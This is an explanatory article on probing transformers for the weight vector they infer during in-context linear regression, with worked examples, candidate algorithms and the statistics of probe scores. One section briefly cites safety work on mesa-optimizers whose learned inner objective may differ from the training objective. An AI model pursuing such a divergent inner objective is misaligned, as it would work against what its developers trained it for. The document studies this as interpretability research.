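# Probing transformers for the weight vector they infer during in-context linear regression

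## Regression from examples in the prompt, and what a linear probe measures

Researchers use in-context linear regression to study how transformers, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, learn from examples in their input. The prompt consists of numbers instead of words. It lists several inputs with their labels, then a final input whose label the network has to predict. A hidden weight vector w produces every label in the prompt, and the next prompt has a different w. The network therefore has to infer w from the examples in each prompt, while its own parameters stay fixed. *Seeing is Believing* (2023) likewise states that w has to be learned when the transformer runs, not when it is trained.

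Statisticians have many well-understood methods for solving linear regression, so researchers can ask which of them, if any, a trained network uses. One way to investigate is to search the network's internal activations for quantities that a given method would have to compute. Researchers usually do this with a linear probe.

### The task

Most later work follows the set-up in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022). A prompt is a sequence x1, y1, x2, y2, …, xn, yn, x-query. Each x is a list of d numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution (d was 20 in the main experiments), and the weight vector w is drawn from the same distribution. The label y = w·x is the sum of the products of matching coordinates of w and x. Training ran for 500,000 steps, each of which used 64 new prompts and adjusted the network's parameters to reduce the squared difference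 between predicted and true labels. The network makes a prediction at every x in the sequence, so each prompt trains it to predict from every number of examples from 0 to n.

The trained network's squared error, divided by d, was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Training used 32 million weight vectors, and Garg and colleagues calculated that even the best match among them would leave an error of about 0.2. Memory therefore cannot explain the network's accuracy, and it must run some procedure on the examples.

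The training loss, however, is only the squared error between the predicted label and the true one, so the network isn't trained to output w. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) treats writing out the weights as a separate task, "in-context weight prediction", and trains for it explicitly. In the standard task, the network might predict w·x-query without ever forming an estimate of w.

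*In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (Hagiwara, 2026) gives a concrete example of that possibility. It constructs a two-layer transformer, with weights set by hand, that fits a straight line to one-coordinate data and closely approximates the least-squares prediction. At each position, the second layer writes the slope multiplied by the difference between that position's input and the average input, and the slope does not appear by itself anywhere. Hagiwara found signs of this construction in a network trained under a penalty that favours sparse weights, but notes that for the published constructions in general, it remains unclear whether training produces them.

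### Moment vector, least squares and ridge regression

Stack the n inputs as the rows of a matrix X and the labels in a column y. The moment vector is Xᵀy: multiply each input by its label and add up the results. The least-squares weights are the vector w that makes the sum of (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² as small as possible. When the examples pin down a single answer, it is

w = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy.

With fewer examples than coordinates, many weight vectors fit perfectly, and the usual choice is the shortest. Ridge regression adds a penalty of λ times the squared length of w, which pulls the answer towards zero and changes the formula to (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, where I is the identity matrix. The penalty helps when labels contain random noise. If the weights and noise are normally distributed, the best possible estimate is ridge regression with λ equal to the noise variance divided by the variance of the weights. Akyürek,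 Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) set out this result in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, where they also trained probes to recover the moment vector and the least-squares weights from a transformer.

A two-dimensional case is enough to show the differences. Let the hidden weight vector be w = (2, −1). The first example is x = (1, 1), with label 2 − 1 = 1. The second is x = (0, 1), with label −1.

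After the first example alone, any weights that add up to 1 fit, and the shortest such vector is (0.5, 0.5). After the second, only one weight vector fits both examples. The moment vector becomes 1·(1, 1) + (−1)·(0, 1) = (1, 0). The matrix XᵀX has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), and its inverse has rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1). Multiplying that inverse by the moment vector gives (2, −1), the true rule. Ridge regression with λ = 1 instead inverts the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), which gives (0.6, −0.2).

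| Vector | After one example | After two examples | Prediction for x = (3, 1) after two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moment vector | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 3 |
| Ridge weights, λ = 1 | (0.33, 0.33) | (0.6, −0.2) | 1.6 |
| Least-squares weights | (0.5, 0.5) | (2, −1) | 5 (correct) |

The moment vector points about 27 degrees away from w here because the two inputs are not orthogonal, and multiplying by the inverse of XᵀX corrects for this. Computing the moment vector takes only multiplication and addition, while computing the least-squares weights also takes division, to invert the matrix. Neither is a linear function of the numbers in the prompt, so a linear probe cannot compute either on its own.

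### Where the network could hold such a vector

A transformer processes its prompt as a sequence of token positions. In the experiments of Akyürek and colleagues, every x and every y had its own position, so a prompt with 40 examples filled 80 positions. The network then applies a series of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier positions, a small feed-forward network transforms each position separately, and both add their output to the vector already there. The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes it as a running sum of the layers' contributions so far. The main network of Akyürek and colleagues had 16 layers and hidden states of 512 numbers, so a full prompt gives 1,280 hidden states to probe.

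Information in these networks flows only forward along the prompt. The hidden state at the position of yn can depend only on the first n examples, so it is a natural place to look for an estimate of the weight vector based on exactly those examples. The hidden state at the next position can also depend on the next input, and the network must produce its prediction there.

### Training and scoring a linear probe

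Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced probes under that name and compared them to thermometers because they take readings at many places in a network without affecting it. Their probes sorted images into classes. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, define a regression probe, which estimates a target made of continuous numbers by multiplying the hidden state a by a matrix and adding a vector b.

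To fit a linear probe, a researcher freezes the trained network, runs it on a fresh set of prompts and records the hidden state at a chosen layer and position. The researcher also computes the target for each prompt, such as the least-squares weights from the formula above, then chooses the matrix and b that minimize the squared error across the prompts. This is itself a linear regression, but it is separate from the one inside the prompt. The regression inside the prompt uses only that prompt's n examples and has a new answer each time, while the researcher uses thousands of prompts to fit one fixed map that has to work for every w. *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?* (2023), for instance, used 2,560 prompts and fitted separate probes for each of 12 layers and for x and y positions.

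The probe must be scored on prompts that were not used to fit it. A probe on 512-dimensional hidden states has 513 parameters for each coordinate of the target, so with 513 or fewer prompts it can generally fit any target perfectly, even random numbers. All positions in a prompt share the same w, so each prompt should also be entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026), which probes robot-control models, similarly splits its data by episode instead of by video frame.

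The usual score is R², the share of the target's variance that the probe explains:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the target from its mean).

A perfect probe scores 1, and always guessing the target's average scores 0. The score has no lower limit, and a probe tested on data unlike its training data can make errors far larger than the target's own spread. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* reports scores below −1 as −1.

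An R² should also be compared with the highest value any probe could reach. Suppose the target is the true w, and the network has seen 10 noiseless examples in 20 dimensions. The examples fix w along ten directions and leave it undetermined along the other ten, so no probe can average better than 10/20 = 0.5, however good the network is. This limit doesn't apply to the least-squares weights, which depend only on the examples, and that is one reason to prefer them as a target.

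### Decoded weights and induced weights

The network's "implicit weight vector" can mean two different things. The decoded weights are the output of a probe fitted to the network's hidden states, while the induced weights are inferred from its predictions. To find the induced weights, Akyürek and colleagues held the examples in a prompt fixed, recorded the network's predictions for many different query inputs, and used least squares to find the vector that best reproduced them. Garg and colleagues had earlier taken a similar measurement by computing the gradient of the prediction with respect to the query. Its direction aligned almost perfectly with w once the prompt contained at least d examples.

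Induced weights exist for any predictor, even one that averages the labels of the nearest examples and uses no weight vector. The fit can show how close to linear the predictions are. Akyürek and colleagues measured this with R² and found that their network was not purely linear in the query when there were fewer examples than coordinates. In that range, the induced weights are only the closest linear approximation to the network's behaviour.

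Decoded weights carry the opposite risk. If a researcher trains a probe to output the least-squares weights, its output will match them as closely as the hidden states allow, whether or not the network's predictions depend on those weights. Hagiwara's construction shows how much induced and decoded weights can differ. Its induced slope is almost exactly the least-squares slope, but the second layer's output has no separate slope for a linear probe to find.

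### Why people look for the weights

Part of the interest comes from AI safety. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, coined the term mesa-optimizer for a learned network that itself runs an optimization, searching among possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. They worried that this inner objective might differ from the one used in training. Under their definition, whether a network is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, which good predictions alone cannot establish. A transformer that fits a linear model during its forward pass (a single run from prompt to output) is a candidate, and the weight vector is what its inner optimization would adjust. von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*,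 proposed that networks trained to predict the next item in a sequence optimize in this way, with the inner weights stored in the activations rather than the trained parameters. They used linear probes as part of their evidence.

A transformer that performs in-context linear regression may still not be a mesa-optimizer. In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied a one-layer transformer with a simplified form of attention, on sequences where a fixed linear rule turns each item into the next. They proved that the trained model performs one step of gradient descent on a least-squares problem if the data meet a certain condition, but that in general it does not learn to perform plain gradient descent. Definitions of mesa-optimization also differ. Zheng and colleagues count a forward pass as mesa-optimization if it is equivalent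 to optimizing an inner objective, while Hubinger and colleagues require a search. A network that computed the least-squares formula directly would contain the inferred weights and meet the looser definition, but it does not appear to perform a search.

### What does recovering a quantity show?

A linear probe tests whether the least-squares weights can be read from a hidden state without multiplying or dividing its entries by one another. The presence of this information alone shows very little, because the prompt already determines the weights, so any hidden state that kept a full copy of the examples would contain them in principle. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion and the raw bytes of the image file. The bytes contain all the information in the photograph, but a person who needs to act quickly can use only the picture.

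Even so, a probe can reach a high R² without the network having learned anything. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, ran a simulation with two hidden variables in which a network with random, untrained weights reached an R² close to 1 once it was about 100 units wide, because its features were varied enough. A network may also hold a quantity that it never uses. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes this problem to the method, because the probe is fitted after the network is trained and its score doesn't take into account how the network produces its output. In the language model Llama-2-7B, Emneby and colleagues fitted an unregularized probe that decoded people's birth years better than the alternatives. When they replaced one person's value along the probe's direction with another's, the model's predicted decade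 came no closer to the second person's than if they had changed nothing.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that a linear probe can also fail when the information is present but in a form that a linear map cannot extract. *Seeing is Believing* shows this even in a transformer that sees only one example with one coordinate. Several of its neurons correlate with the weight, but no single neuron determines it, and pairs of them encode it along curves. So whether or not a probe recovers a quantity, its score alone does not show how the network computes its answer.

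## Choosing the target: what each regression algorithm would leave in the hidden states

To choose a probe's target, researchers usually pick an algorithm that the network might be running and work out which quantities the algorithm needs along the way. *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* (Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark, 2024) calls such a quantity an intermediate, meaning something a transformer uses in its computation that is neither an input nor an output. The same algorithm can have different intermediates, depending on how the network stores its partial results. For example, two networks can both run gradient descent exactly while only one of them ever stores a weight vector.

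### The candidate algorithms

Gradient descent starts from a guess at w, usually zero, and repeatedly moves it in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest. With a step size η and all n examples used at once, the update is

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − (η/n)(XᵀXwₖ − Xᵀy).

The first step from zero gives (η/n)Xᵀy, the moment vector times a constant. Online gradient descent uses one example at a time instead:

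wᵢ = wᵢ₋₁ − η(wᵢ₋₁·xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ.

Ridge regression needs the inverse of XᵀX + λI. The Sherman–Morrison formula builds this inverse up one example at a time. Write Pᵢ for the inverse after i examples, starting from P₀ = I/λ. Then

Pᵢ = Pᵢ₋₁ − (Pᵢ₋₁xᵢxᵢᵀPᵢ₋₁) / (1 + xᵢᵀPᵢ₋₁xᵢ),

and multiplying Pᵢ by the moment vector of the first i examples gives the ridge weights. The only division is by a single number.

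Newton's iteration also approximates an inverse, but it uses all the examples in every step. Write S for XᵀX and start from M₀ = αS, with α small enough. Then

Mₖ₊₁ = 2Mₖ − MₖSMₖ, and wₖ = MₖXᵀy.

Multiplying out gives I − Mₖ₊₁S = (I − MₖS)², so each step of Newton's iteration squares the remaining error, whereas gradient descent multiplies its error by the same matrix at every step. The difference in speed is largest when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measures this unevenness with the condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of S. The number of steps needed grows in proportion to the condition number for gradient descent, but only with its logarithm for Newton's iteration.

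The last candidate predicts the label directly, as a weighted sum of the labels in the prompt:

prediction = a₁y₁ + a₂y₂ + … + aₙyₙ,

where the coefficients depend on the inputs and the query. Every method above can produce its prediction this way if it starts from zero, because its weights are then a linear function of the labels. A network could therefore match any of them without forming w. In the simplified architecture that *Landau theory of quenched criticality in linear in-context learning* (2026) analyses, the prediction is always linear in the prompt's labels.

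### One gradient step, stored in two ways

In the earlier two-example prompt, the inputs are (1, 1) and (0, 1), the labels are 1 and −1, and w = (2, −1), so the correct answer for the query (3, 1) is 5.

Akyürek and colleagues built a transformer by hand that writes the weights into its hidden states. It handles one example at a time, and the work happens at the position of that example's label:

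1. Copy the input from the previous position.
2. Multiply it by the current weights to get a prediction, and subtract the label to get the error.
3. Multiply the error by the input, and subtract a multiple of the result from the weights.
4. Copy the new weights to the position of the next input, and multiply the two to predict the next label.

With initial weights of zero and a step size of 0.5, the first prediction is 0 and the error is −1, so the new weights are (0.5, 0.5). The network stores these weights in fixed coordinates of the hidden state at y1 and copies them to x2, where it predicts 0.5. The second example needs a second pass, in which the error is 0.5 − (−1) = 1.5 and the weights become (0.5, −0.25). The network copies them to the query, where it predicts 1.25. At each stage, a linear probe could recover the weights perfectly by reading the coordinates that hold them.

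This construction shows what a transformer can do, but a trained one is unlikely to follow it literally. One pass takes nine elementary operations, each using one layer, so 40 examples would take hundreds of layers, far more than the networks that Akyürek and colleagues trained had. Some networks other than transformers do keep a running estimate, however. *Dendritic In-Context Learning in a Single-Layer Spiking Neural Network* (2026) reports using probes to recover online gradient descent's estimate at every position in prompts of 20 examples with 10 coordinates. The probes were fitted on 750 prompts and tested on 750 others, where they reached an R² of at least 0.87 at every position except the first, at which both the estimate and the network's state are zero.

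von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, found a way to run gradient descent without storing weights. Changing the weights by Δw has the same effect on the errors as keeping the weights fixed and subtracting Δw·x from each label. A network can therefore update the labels and leave only the residuals, the part of each label that it has not yet explained.

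In their construction, each example is a single token that holds both the input and the label, and the query token has a 0 where its label would be. The layer uses linear self-attention, which leaves out the softmax that normally turns attention scores into positive weights adding up to 1. The layer takes the dot product of a token's input with each example's input, multiplies it by that example's label, adds up the results, and subtracts η/n times the total from the token's own label entry. With η = 1 and n = 2:

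| Token | Input | Label entry before | Subtracted by the layer | Label entry after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | (1, 1) | 1 | ½(2·1 + 1·(−1)) = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second example | (0, 1) | −1 | ½(1·1 + 1·(−1)) = 0 | −1 |
| Query | (3, 1) | 0 | ½(4·1 + 1·(−1)) = 1.5 | −1.5 |

Reversing the sign of the query's entry gives a prediction of 1.5. One step of gradient descent on both examples produces the weights (0.5, 0), which give the same prediction. The layer never writes these weights to any token's hidden state, though a computer running the layer might form them temporarily, depending on the order in which it multiplies the matrices. A second layer would repeat the procedure on the residuals 0.5 and −1 and raise the prediction to 2.

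Training finds this solution, at least in a very small network. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear self-attention on prompts with 10 examples, whose inputs had 10 coordinates each. After they corrected for an arbitrary scaling, the trained parameters matched the construction so closely that averaging the two sets of parameters gave a network with the same loss. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that a single gradient step gives the lowest training loss possible for one such layer.

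Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Their predictions matched a variant in which each layer also multiplies the inputs by I − γXᵀX, where γ is a small number set by training. This multiplication is meant to correct for uneven variation in the inputs. A probe on such a network could look for the transformed inputs as well as the residuals.

### Why a probe for the weights can score zero

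If inputs are as likely to be positive as negative, a linear probe for w on this linear self-attention network has an R² of 0. Reversing the sign of every input in a prompt also reverses the labels, since y = w·x, but leaves w unchanged. Every number in every token therefore changes sign before the layer. The same is true after the layer, because each change it makes is a sum of products of three token entries. The original and reversed prompts are equally common, so each cancels any relationship that a linear probe could use in the other, and the probe's best strategy is to guess the average of w.

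The same argument holds for a probe that reads all positions together, and for a stack of many such layers. It requires that the tokens and layers have no constant terms. A standard transformer has constant terms, softmax and feed-forward networks, so its score may not be exactly zero.

A nonlinear probe at the query position would do little better. That token holds the query input and one prediction score, which together give information about w along only one of d directions. With normally distributed inputs, no probe there could explain more than 1/d of the variance in w, or 5% in 20 dimensions. A nonlinear probe that read every token could in principle do much better, but the probe itself would have to solve the regression from the inputs and residuals.

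The two constructions therefore imply opposite probing results for the same algorithm, gradient descent. A linear probe at a label position recovers the current weights exactly in the construction by Akyürek and colleagues, but a linear probe fails to recover the weights in the one by von Oswald and colleagues, even though the network performs gradient descent exactly. Failing to decode w is evidence against a particular way of storing it, but does not rule out gradient descent. For the second construction, the better targets are the residuals at the examples and the prediction score at the query. Intervention experiments have since found a causally important direction that tracks this score.

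### Inverses that no single position holds

The choice of target matters just as much for algorithms that invert a matrix. With λ = 1, the Sherman–Morrison formula turns the identity matrix into

P₁ = [ 2/3, −1/3 ; −1/3, 2/3 ] after the first example, and

P₂ = [ 0.6, −0.2 ; −0.2, 0.4 ] after the second,

where the semicolon separates the rows. Multiplying P₂ by the moment vector (1, 0) gives the ridge weights (0.6, −0.2). The construction that Akyürek and colleagues give for one such update keeps the whole matrix in a single hidden state. That takes d² numbers, or 400 in 20 dimensions, so the obvious target would be the entries of the inverse at each label position.

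Trained networks need much less space. Akyürek and colleagues found predictions close to ridge regression with only 16 hidden units for 8 coordinates and 32 hidden units for 16 coordinates. The inverse matrices in those cases have 64 and 256 entries, of which 36 and 136 are independent because the matrices are symmetric. A linear probe could not read that many independent numbers from one hidden state of this size, so these networks must work differently.

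The construction by Fu and colleagues for Newton's iteration shows one way to save the space. Instead of the matrix Mₖ, the position of each input x holds the vector Mₖx next to a copy of x, which takes 2d numbers. Each further layer performs one iteration: the attention step computes half of the new vector and the feed-forward network doubles it. For the two-example prompt, once the iteration has converged, the position of (1, 1) holds (1, 0) and the position of (0, 1) holds (−1, 1). Multiplying each of these by its label and adding gives

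1·(1, 0) + (−1)·(−1, 1) = (2, −1),

which is w. The network does this sum only at the end. For k iterations it uses three layers to set up, k layers to iterate and five to read out the answer.

Until the read-out begins, the vectors at the input positions depend only on the inputs, not the labels. No probe, however flexible, could find w there, even though the hardest part of the calculation is finished. The right target in the middle layers is Mₖx for each input x. Von Oswald and colleagues chose a target of this kind in their 2023 paper on mesa-optimization. They used a separate linear probe at each time step to look for the inputs multiplied by a regularized inverse, and the probes improved gradually from layer to layer.

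The choice of token position also depends on whether a position can use information from later examples. Fu and colleagues allow this, and so does the residual update in the worked example above. In a causal transformer, the matching target at each position uses only the examples so far.

### Predictions that need no weight vector

A weighted sum of labels can give the exact least-squares answer. In the two-example prompt, the query is a combination of the two inputs:

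(3, 1) = 3·(1, 1) − 2·(0, 1).

Applying the same coefficients to the labels gives 3·1 − 2·(−1) = 5, the correct prediction, without using w = (2, −1). The intermediate values are the coefficients 3 and −2, which change with every new query, while w is the same for all queries in a prompt.

Part of the calculation may also happen outside the hidden states. von Oswald and colleagues point out that the prediction after one gradient step from zero is a weighted sum of the labels, with each label weighted in proportion to the dot product between its input and the query. For the prompt above, the coefficients are 2 and 0.5, which again gives 1.5. In their layer, these dot products are the attention scores. A researcher testing for this method should therefore examine the attention scores and also probe the hidden state at the query for the result.

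With one coordinate and one example, the choice is between two orders of multiplication. Kantamneni and colleagues note that a network can predict y2 in either of these ways:

y2 = (y1/x1)·x2, or y2 = (x2/x1)·y1.

Let x1 = 2, y1 = 6 and x2 = 5. The first method computes the weight, w = y1/x1 = 3, and multiplies it by x2. The second computes the ratio of the inputs, x2/x1 = 2.5, and multiplies it by y1. Both give 15, but only the first computes w. A network can compute y1/x1 as soon as it reads y1, but it can't compute x2/x1 until it reads x2. A probe for w at the position of y1 is therefore a fairer test of the first method than a probe at x2, where the network could have combined the numbers in more ways.

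Even a network that uses w might store it in another form. Kantamneni and colleagues give the example of a network that multiplies w by x by adding their logarithms and taking the exponential, which would make log w the natural target. They trained 25 small transformers on one-coordinate regression. The smaller ones often did not encode w in any form their probes could detect, while the larger ones often encoded it linearly.

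### Networks trained to output the weights

Some recent work trains the network to output a weight vector, so the researchers know that it computes one. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* adds a final token to the prompt. This token has a slot for the current estimate of w, which starts at zero, and an entry fixed at 1 that distinguishes it from the examples. The fixed entry also removes the sign symmetry that prevented a linear probe from recovering w. On the two-example prompt, a gradient step with η = 1 would put (0.5, 0) in the slot, the same weights that the residual-based network used without storing them.

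A one-layer linear transformer can do no better than a single gradient step when it must output its prediction directly. With a chain of thought, it first generates intermediate steps, appending each new estimate of the weight vector as a token and computing the next estimate from there. Each estimate then has its own position, so it can be found without a probe.

Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni (2025), in *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling*, trained on the weights directly and allowed intermediate steps only afterwards. For inputs that vary more in some directions than others, they proved that the network's steps follow

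wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − (1/n)Γ⁻¹(XᵀXwₖ − Xᵀy).

The matrix Γ corrects for the typical spread of the inputs. Unlike the inverses above, it is the same for every prompt, and the network stores it in its trained parameters. A probe on the hidden states therefore has no variance in Γ to explain.

In *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, Zhang and Cao (2026) extended explicit weight prediction to classification and to ordinary softmax attention. In their construction, the slot at each layer holds exactly one iterate of normalized gradient descent, which rescales the gradient before each step. They also proved that a layer trained to match one step of plain gradient descent learns the normalized version instead.

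Knowing that a network outputs w therefore leaves the algorithm open. Cai and Cao (2026), in *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training*, first trained a network to imitate gradient descent, then trained it further on the true weights. It moved to a faster algorithm that nobody had shown it, the Heavy-Ball method, which adds a fraction of the previous change to each step:

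wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − αₖ(XᵀXwₖ − Xᵀy)/n + βₖ(wₖ − wₖ₋₁).

Here αₖ is the step size and βₖ sets how much of the last change carries over. A probe for the final weights could succeed whichever algorithm the model uses. To tell the algorithms apart, a researcher has to compare the whole sequence of estimates with the iterates of each method.

The slot may also hold something other than a correct iterate. Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, trained a one-layer model on the first K gradient steps for each of M regression problems. They showed that, in the limit of many dimensions, the model learns exact gradient descent if (M/d)(K − 1) is greater than both 1 and d/n. If there are more examples than coordinates but (M/d)(K − 1) is below 1, it performs gradient descent only along the directions its training covered. In other cases, running it for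 more steps than it was trained on can make the estimates grow without limit.

These networks are useful for checking a probing method because the target's location and content are known in advance. They provide no direct evidence about networks trained only to predict labels.

### Targets for each algorithm

The token positions below assume that inputs and labels have separate tokens, except where a row says otherwise.

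| Algorithm | Way of storing | Quantity to probe for | Token position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online gradient descent | Weights written into the hidden state, as in the construction by Akyürek and colleagues | Weights after each example | Label of that example, then the next input |
| Gradient descent on all examples | Residuals in place of labels, as in the construction by von Oswald and colleagues | Residuals; prediction score | Combined input-and-label token of each example; query |
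| Gradient descent or Heavy-Ball, trained to output w | Weights in a marked slot | Each iterate | Slot after the examples, and each token added to it |
| Ridge regression by Sherman–Morrison | Whole inverse in one hidden state | Entries of Pᵢ; moment vector; ridge weights | Label of each example |
| Newton's iteration | Inverse applied to each input, as in the construction by Fu and colleagues | Mₖx in the middle layers; w only in the last few | Each input; query for w |
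| Weighted sum of labels | Coefficients in attention scores or hidden states | Coefficients a₁, …, aₙ; prediction score | Query |
| One coordinate, (y1/x1)·x2 | Weight | y1/x1 | y1 |
| One coordinate, (x2/x1)·y1 | Ratio of inputs | x2/x1 | x2 |

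## How to tell apart targets that resemble one another

A probe for one target can score well because the network stores a different one. The most important case is a network that stores only the moment vector. With many in-context examples, the moment vector points in nearly the same direction as the least-squares weights, so a probe for those weights could reach a high R² without the network doing anything equivalent to inverting a matrix. A short calculation gives the exact R² to expect from such a network.

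### How well the moment vector predicts w

Suppose the labels contain no noise, and every coordinate of the inputs and of w comes independently from a standard normal distribution. Since y = Xw, the moment vector m = Xᵀy equals Sw, where S = XᵀX as before. The sample covariance of the inputs, S/n, is the identity matrix on average but differs from prompt to prompt.

The first coordinate of m/n is a weighted sum of all the coordinates of w:

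(S₁₁/n)w₁ + (S₁₂/n)w₂ + … + (S₁d/n)w_d.

The coefficient of w₁ is the average of n squared normal numbers, so it has mean 1 and variance 2/n. Each of the other d − 1 coefficients is the average of n products of independent normal numbers, with mean 0 and variance 1/n. Adding up the mean squares of the coefficients gives the variance of the whole sum:

1 + 2/n + (d − 1)/n = (n + d + 1)/n.

The covariance of this sum with w₁ is 1. The other coordinates of m are uncorrelated both with w₁ and with the first coordinate of m, so they don't help a linear probe. R² is then the squared covariance divided by the product of the two variances:

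R² = n/(n + d + 1).

Akyürek and colleagues used prompts of up to n = 40 examples, with d = 8 coordinates when they compared predictions and d = 4 when they fitted probes. If a network stored only the moment vector, a linear probe at the end of a 40-example prompt would explain 89% of the variance in the least-squares weights for d = 4 and 82% for d = 8.

The same averages appear in published proofs. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* uses the fact that S² averages n(n + d + 1)I to show that the best one-layer linear transformer that must output w in one step outputs m/(n + d + 1). For that output, the paper's loss formula gives an unexplained share of the variance, 1 − R², of (d + 1)/(n + d + 1). Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, found the same multiplier in a one-layer linear network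 trained to predict labels.

A nonlinear probe could do slightly better because the length of m carries some information about S. Its best guess would still lie along m, since the distribution of the data is unchanged by rotation.

### Fewer examples than coordinates

Without noise, the least-squares weights equal w once n reaches d. When n is less than d, the two targets differ, because the examples determine only the component of w that lies in the span of the inputs. The coordinates of w are independent normal variables with mean zero, so this component provides no information about the rest of w, and the best estimate of the rest is zero. The component is therefore the best estimate of w. It is also the shortest vector that fits the examples, so it is the least-squares solution.

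Rotating the inputs doesn't change their distribution, so every direction is equally likely to be visible. The n visible directions, out of d, therefore hold n/d of the squared length of w on average. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) uses this argument to show that least squares misses an average share of 1 − n/d. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (2019) derives the matching share n/d for the visible part. No probe can recover the true w with an R² above n/d on average.

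A network that stored the least-squares weights perfectly would thus score 1 on those weights and n/d on the true w. A score clearly above n/d for the true w, measured over many prompts, would suggest a mistake, such as test prompts that share their w with training prompts. The limit depends on how the researcher draws w. If only a few coordinates of w were non-zero, fewer than d examples could be enough to identify it.

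The moment vector also predicts the two targets differently when n is below d. The squared length of m averages nd(n + d + 1), that of the least-squares weights averages n, and their dot product averages nd. The R² for the least-squares weights is therefore (nd)² / (n · nd(n + d + 1)) = d/(n + d + 1). For d = 8:

| Examples | Highest R² any probe can reach for the true w | R² for the true w from the moment vector | R² for the least-squares weights from the moment vector |
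|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 40 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The moment vector and the least-squares weights are easiest to tell apart when n equals d. When n is much smaller than d, the inputs are nearly orthogonal and similar in length, so S stretches the part of w in their span by about the same factor in every direction. When n is much larger than d, S/n approaches the identity matrix. Between these extremes, S stretches some directions much more than others, so multiplying by its inverse makes the most difference. A probe score at n = 8 is therefore better evidence for one target over the other than the same score at n = 40.

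### Probing for what the moment vector leaves out

A researcher can also remove the overlap from the target by predicting the least-squares weights from the moment vector with a linear regression across prompts, subtracting the prediction, and probing for the remainder. In the earlier two-example prompt, m = (1, 0) and the least-squares weights are (2, −1). With n = d = 2 and standard normal inputs, the regression predicts m/5 = (0.2, 0), so the new target is (1.8, −1). If a hidden state holds only the moment vector, a probe scores 0 on this target, because the residuals of a linear regression are uncorrelated with its inputs.

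A low score on the remainder is easy to misread, though, because the hidden state may hold the least-squares weights w perfectly but not the moment vector m. In that case, with d = 8 and n = 40, the target is w − m/49 and the probe's R² is only (d + 1)/(n + d + 1) = 0.18.

Giving the probe the moment vector as an extra input avoids this problem. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) proposed the general method for language models. The method fits one probe on a baseline alone and another on the baseline together with the hidden state, then subtracts the first score from the second. The more common comparison, between a probe on the hidden state and a probe on the baseline, can mislead when the hidden state and the baseline contain different parts of the answer. In the language model RoBERTa, that comparison suggested that information about parts of speech faded in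 the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already available from the word itself had faded.

For regression, the baseline is the moment vector and the score is R². The expected results for d = 8 and n = 40 are:

| The hidden state holds | R² for the least-squares weights | R² for the remainder | Gain in R² over the moment vector alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moment vector | 0.82 | 0 | 0 |
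| Least-squares weights | 1 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0.18 |
| Only the remainder | 0.18 | 1 | 0.18 |

The last row is the regression version of the problem that Hewitt and colleagues describe. The hidden state supplies everything that the moment vector lacks, but the common comparison would make it look worse than useless, with a score of 0.18 − 0.82, or about −0.63 from the unrounded values.

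A gain of 0.18 is the largest possible when only 0.18 was left to explain, and dividing the gain by that amount gives 1. A gain of zero means that a linear probe can't find anything in the hidden state about the least-squares weights beyond what the moment vector provides. A partial gain shows that the hidden state holds something more than the moment vector, but this could be a later iterate of gradient descent or the ridge weights instead of the least-squares weights.

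Ridge weights are especially hard to distinguish from w. With d = 8, n = 40 and λ = 1, ridge regression typically shrinks w by about 1% to 8%, depending on the direction, so a probe could reach an R² close to 1 whether the transformer encodes w or the ridge weights. Noisier labels and a larger λ would separate the two more.

All these comparisons need a separate fit for each n. Suppose half the prompts have 8 examples and half have 40, again with d = 8. A single probe fitted to the moment vectors of both groups reaches an R² of 0.55, because it must use the same multiplier for short and long prompts. A network that stored m/(n + d + 1) would score 0.64. Conditional probing would then show a gain of 0.09, even though the network only rescaled the moment vector for prompt length. Akyürek and colleagues avoided this by training a separate probe for each number of examples.

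### Why one change of covariance is not enough

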